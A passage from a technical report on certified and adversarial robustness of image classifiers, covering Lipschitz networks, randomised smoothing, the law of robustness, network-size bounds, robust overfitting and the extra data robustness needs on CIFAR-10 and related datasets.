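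| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | synthetic | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | synthetic | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When trained without added images, the larger LipNeXt had clean accuracy 3.5 points higher than the smaller one, but its certified accuracy at the largest radius was 2.6 points lower. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images, increasing the model from 256 to 512 million weights improved every accuracy figure.

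These radii are small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 numbers, alters each by about two thirds of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Even the largest radius in the table is below the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for ℓ2 attacks. The best network in the leaderboard's 2020 edition had 80.53% robust accuracy at 0.5, about 25 points above LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 0.42. But some of the images that LipNeXt can't certify may also be safe, and a better attack might lower the other network's figure, so the gap doesn't show how much less robust LipNeXt is.

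On ImageNet, the LipNeXt with two billion weights reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet had already reached 52.3% and 40.7% with 86 million weights, though it used synthetic training images and LipNeXt didn't. LipNeXt gained only half a point of certified accuracy with more than twenty times as many weights. At a radius of 1, its gain over an earlier network, LiResNet, was larger. A LipNeXt trained for that radius reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with LiResNet's 18.8% and 14.2%. Its clean accuracy was 16 points lower than that of the LipNeXt trained for 36/255, so certified training also involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

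### When the proof is wrong

A certificate is valid only if L really is an upper bound. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate of L too small and every certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in a published certification program. The program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for an even larger share of the images.

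Rounding can cause errors too. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout, including in training. Methods that compute an upper bound on a layer's norm avoid the problem with the power method, but not rounding errors.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a smooth score without constraining the network. As Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, describe it, the program adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and chooses the most common label. If this label has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has probability p₂, the certified ℓ2 radius is

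$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big],$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 1.16. Brau and colleagues explain that this is another Lipschitz certificate. However steep the original network is, Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

However, the program can only estimate these probabilities. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.60. Hu and colleagues say that randomised smoothing usually needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes per picture, compared with one for a Lipschitz-constrained network. They also object that a small share of the certificates, typically below 0.1%, may be false.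 Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for certifying against ℓ2 attacks.

### Does the limit itself lower accuracy?

Liang and Huang warn that a global limit on the Lipschitz constant can lower accuracy, and they base this warning on the function 1/x. That example is about matching a function's values, not choosing the right label, so it can't show that smooth classifiers must be less accurate.

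*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose central part follows a differential equation. These networks can still approximate any continuous function if either the central part's Lipschitz constant or the norms of the weight matrices around it are limited. Limiting both makes the networks less expressive. This result is also about matching a function's values, so the same caution applies.

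Training is a different matter, because it minimises a loss that depends on the size of the scores as well as on the labels. For two classes with labels y = ±1, the usual loss is

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\tau\,y f(x)}\big).$$

The number τ, called the temperature, is normally 1. A conventional network can reduce this loss towards zero by making all its scores larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't do this if inputs from different classes are close together. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to the default temperature.

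Even when a 1-Lipschitz network can represent a perfectly accurate classifier, a less accurate one may have a lower loss. In an example constructed for this report, 90% of inputs are at x = 0 and positive, and the other 10% are at x = 0.2 and negative. The 1-Lipschitz score 0.1 − x labels them all correctly. But when τ = 1, the loss is lowest when the score is about 2.22 at x = 0 and 2.02 at x = 0.2, which labels everything positive and gives 90% accuracy. When τ = 100, the loss is lowest at scores of about 0.11 and −0.09, and accuracy is 100%. The change happens at τ ≈ 14.

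The better setting depends on the attack radius. At a radius of 0.05, the accurate classifier is also robust on every input. At 0.15, an attacker can move both inputs to the same point, so robust accuracy can't exceed 90%. A classifier that always answers "positive" reaches that limit.

Béthune and colleagues prove a more general version of this contrast. Training comes closer to maximising accuracy as τ rises, and as τ falls towards zero it approaches the classifier with the largest average certificate, where certificates on misclassified inputs count as negative. That classifier can be barely better than guessing even when the classes don't overlap. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, changing the loss settings also raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, or the reverse.

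The choice of loss probably also explains part of the difference between AOL and LipNeXt in the table. AOL has lower clean accuracy than either LipNeXt model trained without added images, but higher certified accuracy at 108/255. Prach and Lampert, who designed AOL, added to the loss a temperature that divides the scores instead of multiplying them. According to Brau and colleagues, raising this temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

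Béthune and colleagues trained a small 1-Lipschitz network to 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a suitable temperature or margin setting. The network had no batch normalisation or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They say that 1-Lipschitz networks are as accurate as conventional ones, and such networks can indeed represent the same decisions, at least for two classes. But 88.2% is well below the roughly 95% that ordinary training achieves. LipNeXt narrowed this gap to two or three points, using synthetic images and 512 million weights.

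Liang and Huang's concern about accuracy is therefore reasonable for trained networks, even though their example doesn't support it. The evidence suggests that the main causes of lower accuracy are the loss, the layer designs and the amount of training data. Researchers have proved that some 1-Lipschitz designs can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function, but Brau and colleagues say that nobody knows whether this is also true for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

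### A test in a different norm

Liang and Huang also tested a Lipschitz-constrained network directly. They ran AutoAttack on the best CIFAR-10 model from the paper that introduced BCOP, a method for building orthogonal convolutional layers. The model had 72.2% clean accuracy and 8.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks of the time reached 59.5% robust accuracy at that radius. Liang and Huang concluded that the constraint greatly reduces accuracy and adds little robustness.

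But BCOP limits the ℓ2 norm of each layer, and the attack was in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, twelve times the smallest radius at which researchers usually certify such networks on CIFAR-10 (36/255). To certify a prediction at radius 1.74, a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of about 2.46. The networks with up to 59.5% robust accuracy, by contrast, were trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

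BCOP's 8.4% is still better than the practically zero robust accuracy of Liang and Huang's norm-regularised networks at this radius. Their test shows that an ℓ2 constraint gives weak protection against large ℓ∞ attacks, but it doesn't measure how well BCOP resists the ℓ2 attacks its constraint is suited to. They point out that BCOP changes the network's architecture and computation, so its effects may not come from the smaller norms. That is a fair objection, but it applies to the loss of clean accuracy as much as to any gain in robustness. Later constrained networks reached 81% to 85% clean accuracy without added images, so BCOP's low 72.2% was at least partly due to its design or training.

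An ℓ2 certificate gives some protection against small ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 1/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 55.4/255, so a certificate for 72/255 covers it. The largest LipNeXt in the table is therefore at least 68.6% accurate against every ℓ∞ attack of that size. Hou and Liu's network, adversarially trained at 1/255, was 85.66% accurate under AutoAttack, but it has no guarantee against other attacks.

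### Certificates from steeper networks

A robustness certificate doesn't require a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) reports results for one type of network trained with two settings, each averaged over nine runs.

| Average Lipschitz constant | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
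| 288.3 | 39.8% | 25.9% | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| 24.4 | 33.5% | 25.3% | 19.0% | 13.8% |

The steeper networks had a Lipschitz constant almost twelve times as large, yet they certified slightly more images at the smallest radius and had 6.3 points more clean accuracy. They certified fewer images at the larger radii.

By the multiclass formula, the steeper networks need a margin of about 58 to certify a radius of 36/255, and the others need about 4.9. These margins are possible because nothing forces the scores to stay small. The developers do need a known upper bound on the constant that isn't much larger than its true value. Ordinary training makes such a bound hard to obtain. Béthune and colleagues prove that an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit as its training loss approaches zero. The bound given by the product of the layer norms is usually too loose to help.

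## How large must a robust network be?

The proof for separated classes shows that an accurate and robust network exists, but it puts no limit on the network's size. The number of parameters (weights) a robust network needs depends on how large the attack is compared with the distance between classes, and on whether the network must be robust only on its training pictures or also on new ones.

### Fitting the training pictures

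Suppose a network must correctly label every input in a ball around each of N training points. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, call this robust memorisation. Its difficulty depends on the robustness ratio ρ, the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. At ρ = 0 the network only has to label the training points themselves. At ρ = 1 two balls with different labels touch, and no continuous function can label both correctly.

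For ReLU networks and ℓ2 distances, Kim and colleagues prove that the following numbers of parameters are enough for any N points with d coordinates. The formulas leave out constants, logarithmic factors and a term of about d for the connections to the input. The CIFAR-10 figures use N = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Upper end for CIFAR-10 | Sufficient parameters | For CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
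| up to 1/(5N√d) | 0.000000072 | √N | 224 |
| up to 1/(5√d) | 0.0036 | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | up to 22,000 |
| up to 1 | 1 | N d² ρ⁴ | up to 470 billion |

Memorising N arbitrary labels takes about √N parameters even without robustness, so robustness requires almost no extra parameters in the first range. But for CIFAR-10, the first range covers attack radii of at most 0.000002, and the second covers radii of at most 0.1. This is because two CIFAR-10 pictures can't be more than √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart in ℓ2, so half the smallest distance between classes is at most 27.7. RobustBench's ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is always in the third range, where the formula gives 47 million parameters at ρ = 0.1 and 30 billion at ρ = 0.5.

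The result for the second range is also weaker than it looks, because it lets the network mislabel an arbitrarily small but nonzero share of each ball. A random change would almost never land there, but an attacker who searched for it might. Kim and colleagues can remove this error by adding neurons whose output, unlike a ReLU neuron's, jumps from one value to another.

The construction projects the points onto a space with m dimensions. This shrinks the distances between points by a factor of roughly √(m/d), while the balls keep their radius. The balls stay apart if ρ is at most 0.4√(m/d), so m has to grow in proportion to ρ²d, and a few dimensions are enough when ρ is small. The network can then divide the smaller space into a grid, number the cells, and memorise the label for each number. In the second range, some balls cross the edges of cells, and the network makes its errors in thin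 strips along these edges. Steeper ReLU functions make the strips thinner, so the construction relies on steep functions.

### Why the first layer must be wide

Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require at least ρ² min{N − 1, d} neurons in the first layer. One such dataset consists of the origin, labelled 2, and the d points e₁, …, e_d, all labelled 1, where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Points with different labels are at distance 1, so the balls have radius ρ/2.

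A first layer with m neurons computes m weighted sums of the input. If m is less than d, some changes to the input leave all these sums, and therefore the network's output, the same. Suppose one such change v lies within ρ of some e_j. Then there is an input in the ball around the origin and another in the ball around e_j that differ by exactly v. The network gives both the same output, although they should get different labels.

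A robust network must therefore keep all undetectable changes at least ρ away from every e_j. But the squared distances from e₁, …, e_d to the space of undetectable changes add up to at most m, so at least one of them is no more than m/d. It follows that

$$\rho^2\le \frac md,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\rho^2 d.$$

With three inputs and a single neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃, each e_j is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 from the nearest change that leaves the neuron's output the same. No network with this first layer can be robust on these four points if ρ is above 0.58.

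With CIFAR-10's N and d, the lower bound at ρ = 0.5 is 768 neurons. Their connections to the input alone have 2.4 million weights, far fewer than the 30 billion parameters in the upper bound. When N is larger than d, the construction for the upper bound also has a width of about ρ²d, so the two bounds agree on width but differ greatly in the total number of parameters.

These results are for ℓ2 distances, while most attacks on CIFAR-10 use ℓ∞. For ℓ∞, Kim and colleagues find a dataset that needs min{N − 1, d} first-layer neurons when ρ exceeds ½. By Yang and colleagues' ℓ∞ measurements, ρ is about 0.29 for the CIFAR-10 training images at the usual radius and 0.66 for SVHN. SVHN is above the threshold but may not need 3,072 neurons, because the lower bounds hold for a worst-case dataset and real images may be easier.

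### Labelling unseen pictures robustly

Memorisation bounds apply only near the training pictures. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) attribute the difficulty of being robust on new pictures to the limited expressive power of networks. For some data with separated classes, a network of moderate size can be robust on its training set, but the size needed to be robust on new inputs as well grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

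An example made up for this report shows how this can happen. Suppose all but one of a picture's d numbers are either 0 or 1, which gives 2^(d−1) possible patterns, and each pattern has a fixed label that was chosen at random. The remaining number is 0.51 if the label is positive and 0.49 if it is negative. A classifier that uses only this number has 100% clean accuracy and needs just one weight and a threshold.

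An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 8/255 can set that number to 0.5 in every picture. A robust classifier must then assign the correct label to each pattern. Any two patterns differ by 1 in at least one position, so the classes are separated and a robust network exists. But networks with P parameters can produce every possible labelling of at most about P² points, by a classical bound that Kim and colleagues also use. Handling every labelling of the patterns therefore requires P to be at least about 2^((d−1)/2), which is roughly a thousand for d = 21 and 10¹⁵ for d = 101. This requirement still grows exponentially with d if errors are allowed on a tenth of the patterns.

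Separation alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a robust network of practical size exists, even when a tiny network is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs. Photographs are presumably much easier to label robustly than the randomly labeled patterns in this example. Pictures of cats resemble each other in ways a network can learn, while nothing about one pattern helps to label another. Nobody knows how large a network would have to be to label photographs as robustly as people do.

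### The law of robustness

Another group of results asks how many parameters a network needs in order to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network that fits n training points with noisy labels, where each point has d coordinates. They prove that with p parameters its global Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

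apart from logarithmic factors. Merely fitting the labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd.

Labels are noisy when the input doesn't fully determine them. Suppose the correct labels are 1 and −1, and someone flips 10% of them at random. The best possible prediction then has a mean squared error of 0.36. A network with a lower error on its training data must have fitted some of the random flips, and the law applies only to such networks.

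The proof also needs the inputs to be concentrated, a condition known as isoperimetry. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L, the output at a random input must be close to its average:

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\,\big]\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy this with a moderate constant c, if we scale the inputs to a typical length of about 1.

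Now take one fixed function and labels that are 1 or −1 at random. A smooth function rarely moves far from its average, so it can't often equal both 1 and −1. For at least one of the two labels, the probability that it gives that output is at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half the training points have that label, so the chance of fitting all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A family of networks with p parameters behaves like a collection of about eᵖ different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

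$$e^{p}\times e^{-nd/L^2}=e^{\,p-nd/L^2},$$

which is negligible if L is well below √(nd/p).

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, 17.5 for 500,000, and 1 for 154 million. These values assume that a typical picture has length 1. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the length is nearer 28, so the Lipschitz constants are about 28 times smaller.

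The rate can't be improved much in general. If the training points are at least 1 apart, as random points on a high-dimensional sphere almost always are, we can place a smooth bump at each point, with the point's label as its height, and add the bumps. Describing this function takes n(d + 1) numbers: the coordinates and label of every training point.

### How much the law predicts

We need to know the constants to predict the size of a real network. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version of the law with every constant written out. With CIFAR-10's n and d, c = 1 and the noisiest labels the theorem allows, his bound on the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true requirement may be much larger, but the proven bound gives no useful number for a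 real network. The law is useful because it shows how the required size grows with n and d.

The right value of d is also uncertain. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so images may vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using this smaller number, the effective dimension, as d when comparing the law with real networks, a comparison they call highly speculative. For MNIST, effective dimensions of 15 to 150 give predicted sizes of one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The law matches these results only very roughly, though better than the rule of one parameter per training example does.

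For ImageNet, they predict that a good robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with the 0.1 to 1 billion in robust networks at the time. This assumes an effective dimension of roughly a thousand or more. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would give only 560 million parameters. They have a reason to prefer a higher effective dimension, because inputs confined to a small region behave in the theorem as if they had more dimensions. Even so, the effective dimension is too uncertain for the law to show that ImageNet networks were too small.

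Several variants of the law change its assumptions:

- Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, show that a two-layer network with k neurons and bounded weights has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k) on random data. A constant near 1 then takes about n neurons, or nd weights. For deeper networks, their bound falls exponentially with the number of layers.
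- Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption of concentrated inputs. As Peter describes their results, the bound becomes √(n/p), so the factor of d disappears and about n parameters may be enough. A second bound, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters, grows like n^(1/d). With CIFAR-10's n and d, this is 1.004.
- Peter extends the law to inputs that are less tightly concentrated, to mixtures of different kinds of input, to networks with several outputs, and to training examples that depend on one another. The factor of nd/p remains in each case.

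Bubeck and Sellke's version of the law assumes that the weights aren't extremely large. They prove that without this assumption, the law can fail for networks with three or more layers. They also show that training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't get around the size requirement.

### Distance to the boundary instead of steepness

The law limits how smooth a small network can be. But steep networks can be robust, so perhaps a small network could be robust without being smooth.

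Von Berg and colleagues prove a version of the law that rules this out under similar assumptions. They replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this distance depends only on the classifier's decisions. If a two-class classifier fits its training data clearly better than any classifier in its family can do on new data, the average distance is at most of order

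$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family, and it must be at least n. Therefore p must be about nd to keep the average distance from shrinking as d grows, the same as for a smooth network.

The theorem's restriction to finite families is small, because a computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent only finitely many networks of a given design, and p is at most 22 times the number of weights. For infinite families, von Berg and colleagues bound only the average certified distance, which is the score divided by the Lipschitz constant.

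The proof uses the signed distance and needs the same conditions on boundary inputs and the input space. Without these conditions, the proven limit is p/(n√d), so about n√d parameters might be enough. For CIFAR-10, that would be 2.8 million instead of 154 million. But the conditions are mild for images, so the larger figure is more relevant.

When p is about n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072, on a scale where random pictures are about 1.4 apart. This fits well with the memorisation results, where Kim and colleagues can protect balls of relative radius up to 1/(5√d) with fewer than about N parameters, but their construction needs rapidly more for larger radii. Both results suggest that robustness requires many more parameters once the protected distance exceeds roughly 1/√d of the distance between pictures.

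### Experiments with wider networks

Von Berg and colleagues tested whether larger networks have decision boundaries farther from the data. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, until training accuracy reached at least 99%. They attacked the test images at increasing ℓ2 radii, up to 2.0, and recorded the smallest change that altered each prediction.

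On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy. Convolutional networks showed a similar rise. The usual weight norms did not follow test accuracy in this way. On MNIST, the distance also grew with width in networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so the pattern doesn't depend on a continuous score.

The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception, because the distance first fell as the networks became wider. The narrowest had trained for up to seven epochs and the widest for only two, and longer training tends to increase the margins. When all the networks trained for seven epochs, the distance rose with width throughout. It also rose at large widths when von Berg and colleagues extended the original experiment to 16,384 neurons per layer.

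These results support the direction of the law but not its rate. The largest fully connected network on CIFAR-10 had about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of nd, and the distance had already begun to level off. The theorem doesn't predict where the leveling off should begin, because it gives only an upper limit on the distance. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks that are both robust and accurate.

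The distances are also approximate. Von Berg and colleagues call them conservative because they assigned a distance of 2.0 to pictures on which every attack failed. But an attack may miss the smallest change that causes a misclassification, which makes the estimated distance too large.

### The two premises

The first premise is that the inputs are concentrated. A picture's Euclidean length has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so with d = 3,072 and c = 1, isoperimetry would keep it within 0.1 of its average for all but about four pictures in ten million. Real photographs vary far more in length. For example, a uniform dark grey picture with pixel values of 0.25 is half as long as one with values of 0.5.

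The theorems allow the data to be a mixture of several concentrated groups, such as dark and bright pictures, if there are few groups compared with the number of training examples. A larger c can also account for more variation, but it weakens the bounds. Using artificial normally distributed data, von Berg and colleagues found that when c was moderate, the distance rose with network width and then levelled off. When c was large, the distance became irregular and fell for the widest networks.

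The second premise is that the best achievable error is above zero, so Bubeck and Sellke require noise in the labels themselves. They explain that without noise, the family might contain a smooth function with perfect accuracy, and no lower bound on the family's size could then hold. The existence theorems assume separated classes, in which every picture has one definite label, so the two sets of assumptions are incompatible.

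Von Berg and colleagues' theorem assumes only that no classifier in the family has zero error on new inputs. This can be true even when the classes are separated, if the networks are too small or unsuitably designed. But once the family includes an accurate and robust network, the assumption fails and the theorem no longer limits the distance to the boundary.

If the pictures form two distant clusters, one for each class, a single straight boundary halfway between them is accurate and robust for any number of training examples. With 3,072 inputs, this boundary takes 3,073 parameters, however large nd becomes. If someone flips 10% of the labels at random, the same boundary is still the best classifier for new pictures. A network that also fits the flipped labels must put small regions of the wrong class inside each cluster, and the law then applies. The law does not apply if training stops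 before the network fits those labels, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping for this reason.

Even where the premises hold, nd parameters are necessary but may not be sufficient. Peter cites work that uses a different measure of sensitivity to study two simplified kinds of network. One kind became robust at about nd parameters, while the other, whose first-layer weights stay random, remained fragile at every size.

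## If accurate and robust networks exist, why does training not find them?

Adversarial training nearly finds such a network for the pictures it trains on, but the network is much less robust on new ones. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it labelled 93.45% of the training pictures correctly but only 43.51% of the test pictures, a drop of 49.94 points. Its clean accuracy fell much less, from 99.84% to 83.51%. With ordinary training, clean accuracy fell by only 6.2 points.

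The failure is therefore largely a failure to generalise, which means doing as well on new examples as on the training examples. Researchers disagree about the cause. There may be too few training pictures, the pictures may contain patterns that are useful but easy to alter, or the search for weights may go wrong.

### Overfitting under attack

Ordinary training can usually continue long after a network has fitted its training set without doing any harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this isn't true of adversarial training. In their CIFAR-10 run, the program cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 epochs. Robust accuracy on the test pictures jumped to its peak shortly afterwards and then declined, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. They call this robust overfitting,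 and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and attack | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The obvious remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. Rice and colleagues chose that version using the test pictures, which makes the results in the middle column look slightly better than they should. Even so, plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the 56.6% reported for TRADES against the same kind of attack, and TRADES lost more than six points when they let it run to the end. They also tried weight penalties, two ways of altering the training pictures, and extra unlabelled data. None of these beat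 early stopping when training ran to the end, although some intermediate versions of the network trained with unlabelled data did better. Changing the size of the network didn't prevent the decline either.

Early stopping recovers about eight percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network still misclassifies more than 40% of test images under attack, so overfitting late in training explains only part of the problem.

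Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which Rice and colleagues didn't. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network can't rely too much on any of them. The table gives accuracy without and with dropout for adversarial training, robust self-training (λ = 2) and TRADES (β = 6).

| Dataset and method | Clean, test | Robust, test | Robust, training |
|---|---|---|---|
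| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7% → 93.1% | 54.2% → 57.9% | 79.9% → 64.4% |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 92.4% → 95.2% | 51.4% → 55.2% | 87.4% → 66.5% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.8% → 93.5% | 58.1% → 63.2% | 82.0% → 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% → 85.2% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 93.5% → 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 83.9% → 85.5% | 41.8% → 40.2% | 85.3% → 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.5% → 84.7% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 91.2% → 78.8% |

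Dropout raised clean accuracy in every row and robust accuracy in every SVHN row. On CIFAR-10 it raised robust accuracy only for TRADES and slightly lowered it for the other two methods.

Dropout narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, but mostly by making the networks worse on the training pictures. For robust self-training on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by ten points while robust accuracy on new pictures fell. With dropout, the estimated Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.2 to 31.6 for adversarial training and from 23.8 to 34.5 for robust self-training. These figures, from their own paper, don't support their claim that dropout made the networks locally smoother for all methods.

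### Learning robustly may need more examples

A large gap between training and test accuracy often means that the training set is too small. But CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for about 95% clean accuracy, so a lack of data can explain the gap only if robustness needs more examples than accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that it sometimes does.

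They study two normally distributed classes with opposite means. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise of standard deviation 5. The learner doesn't know which class has the positive mean for each feature. In a single training example, each feature has the same sign as its class mean only 58% of the time. But if the learner multiplies that example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier, the errors largely cancel across the features, and clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

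Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 0.5, a tenth of the noise. The errors no longer cancel, because the attacker pushes each feature against its weight, whether or not that weight is correct. The attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise in the weights inflates that sum. With one training example, the score on a new input averages 10,000 and the attack can lower it by about 20,000. Averaging several examples makes the weights less noisy:

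| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | above 99.9% | about 29% |
| 9 | above 99.9% | about 99% |
| 16 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

A cleverer learner can't avoid the need for more data. Schmidt and colleagues prove that in the hardest version of this problem that one example can still solve, the number needed for robustness is about

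$$n\approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

up to constants and a factor of log d. With substantially fewer examples, every learning method has a robust error of nearly one half. Their proof considers what a learner can know from n examples. If n is small, the best estimate of the class means is less than ε in every feature. The attacker can then shift inputs from both classes by that estimate, and nothing in the training data helps to tell the shifted classes apart.

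The extra data isn't always necessary. In another of their models, every feature is +1 or −1, and an attacker can change each one by less than 1. Rounding each feature back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack, so one example is again enough for robustness. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of pictures needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

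Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. With very little data, adversarial training can even increase robust error. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports an experiment that used 20 training images from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, and an attack that changes the lighting. Average robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, with early stopping in both cases.

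### A table that nobody can learn

The extra factor of √d is modest, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. But Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which the number of examples needed for robustness grows exponentially with the number of features.

For example, suppose each input has 20 large features, each randomly +1 or −1, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A table assigns each combination a label chosen by coin toss. Each input also has one tiny feature, which is positive for one label and negative for the other.

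As with the randomly labelled patterns in the discussion of network size, a classifier can reach perfect clean accuracy using the tiny feature alone. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but it must encode the whole table. A learner has to fill in that table from examples, and one entry gives no information about the others.

With 50,000 training examples, a new input has at most a 50,000/1,048,576 ≈ 4.8% chance of matching a combination in the training set. The attacker sets the tiny feature to zero, so on all other inputs the learner can only guess. Averaged over all possible tables, the expected robust accuracy is therefore at most

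$$\frac12+\frac{50{,}000}{2^{21}}\approx 52.4\%.$$

This bound applies to every learning method and to networks of any size. Reaching 90% would take about 1.7 million examples, and each additional large feature would double that number.

Prach and Lampert also looked for signs of the same problem in real data. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Each doubling of the number of training images raised certified accuracy by about five points. They kept the total amount of training constant, so the larger subsets didn't benefit from extra computation. Training for longer on the same images helped much less.

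Their networks could also fit the training pictures robustly. One had almost perfect certified accuracy on them at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius, but did much worse on test pictures. The architecture could also generalise well in the ordinary sense. By changing only one setting of the loss, they trained the same network to either 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy, or 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.

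To look for something like the tiny feature, they split each picture into principal components, which are directions in the space of pictures, ordered by how much the dataset varies along them. They then trained new networks on pictures that kept only some of the components.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
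| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

CIFAR-10 contains faint but informative directions. Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can classify 85% of test pictures correctly from them. A robust network can hardly use these components, because a small attack can overwrite them.

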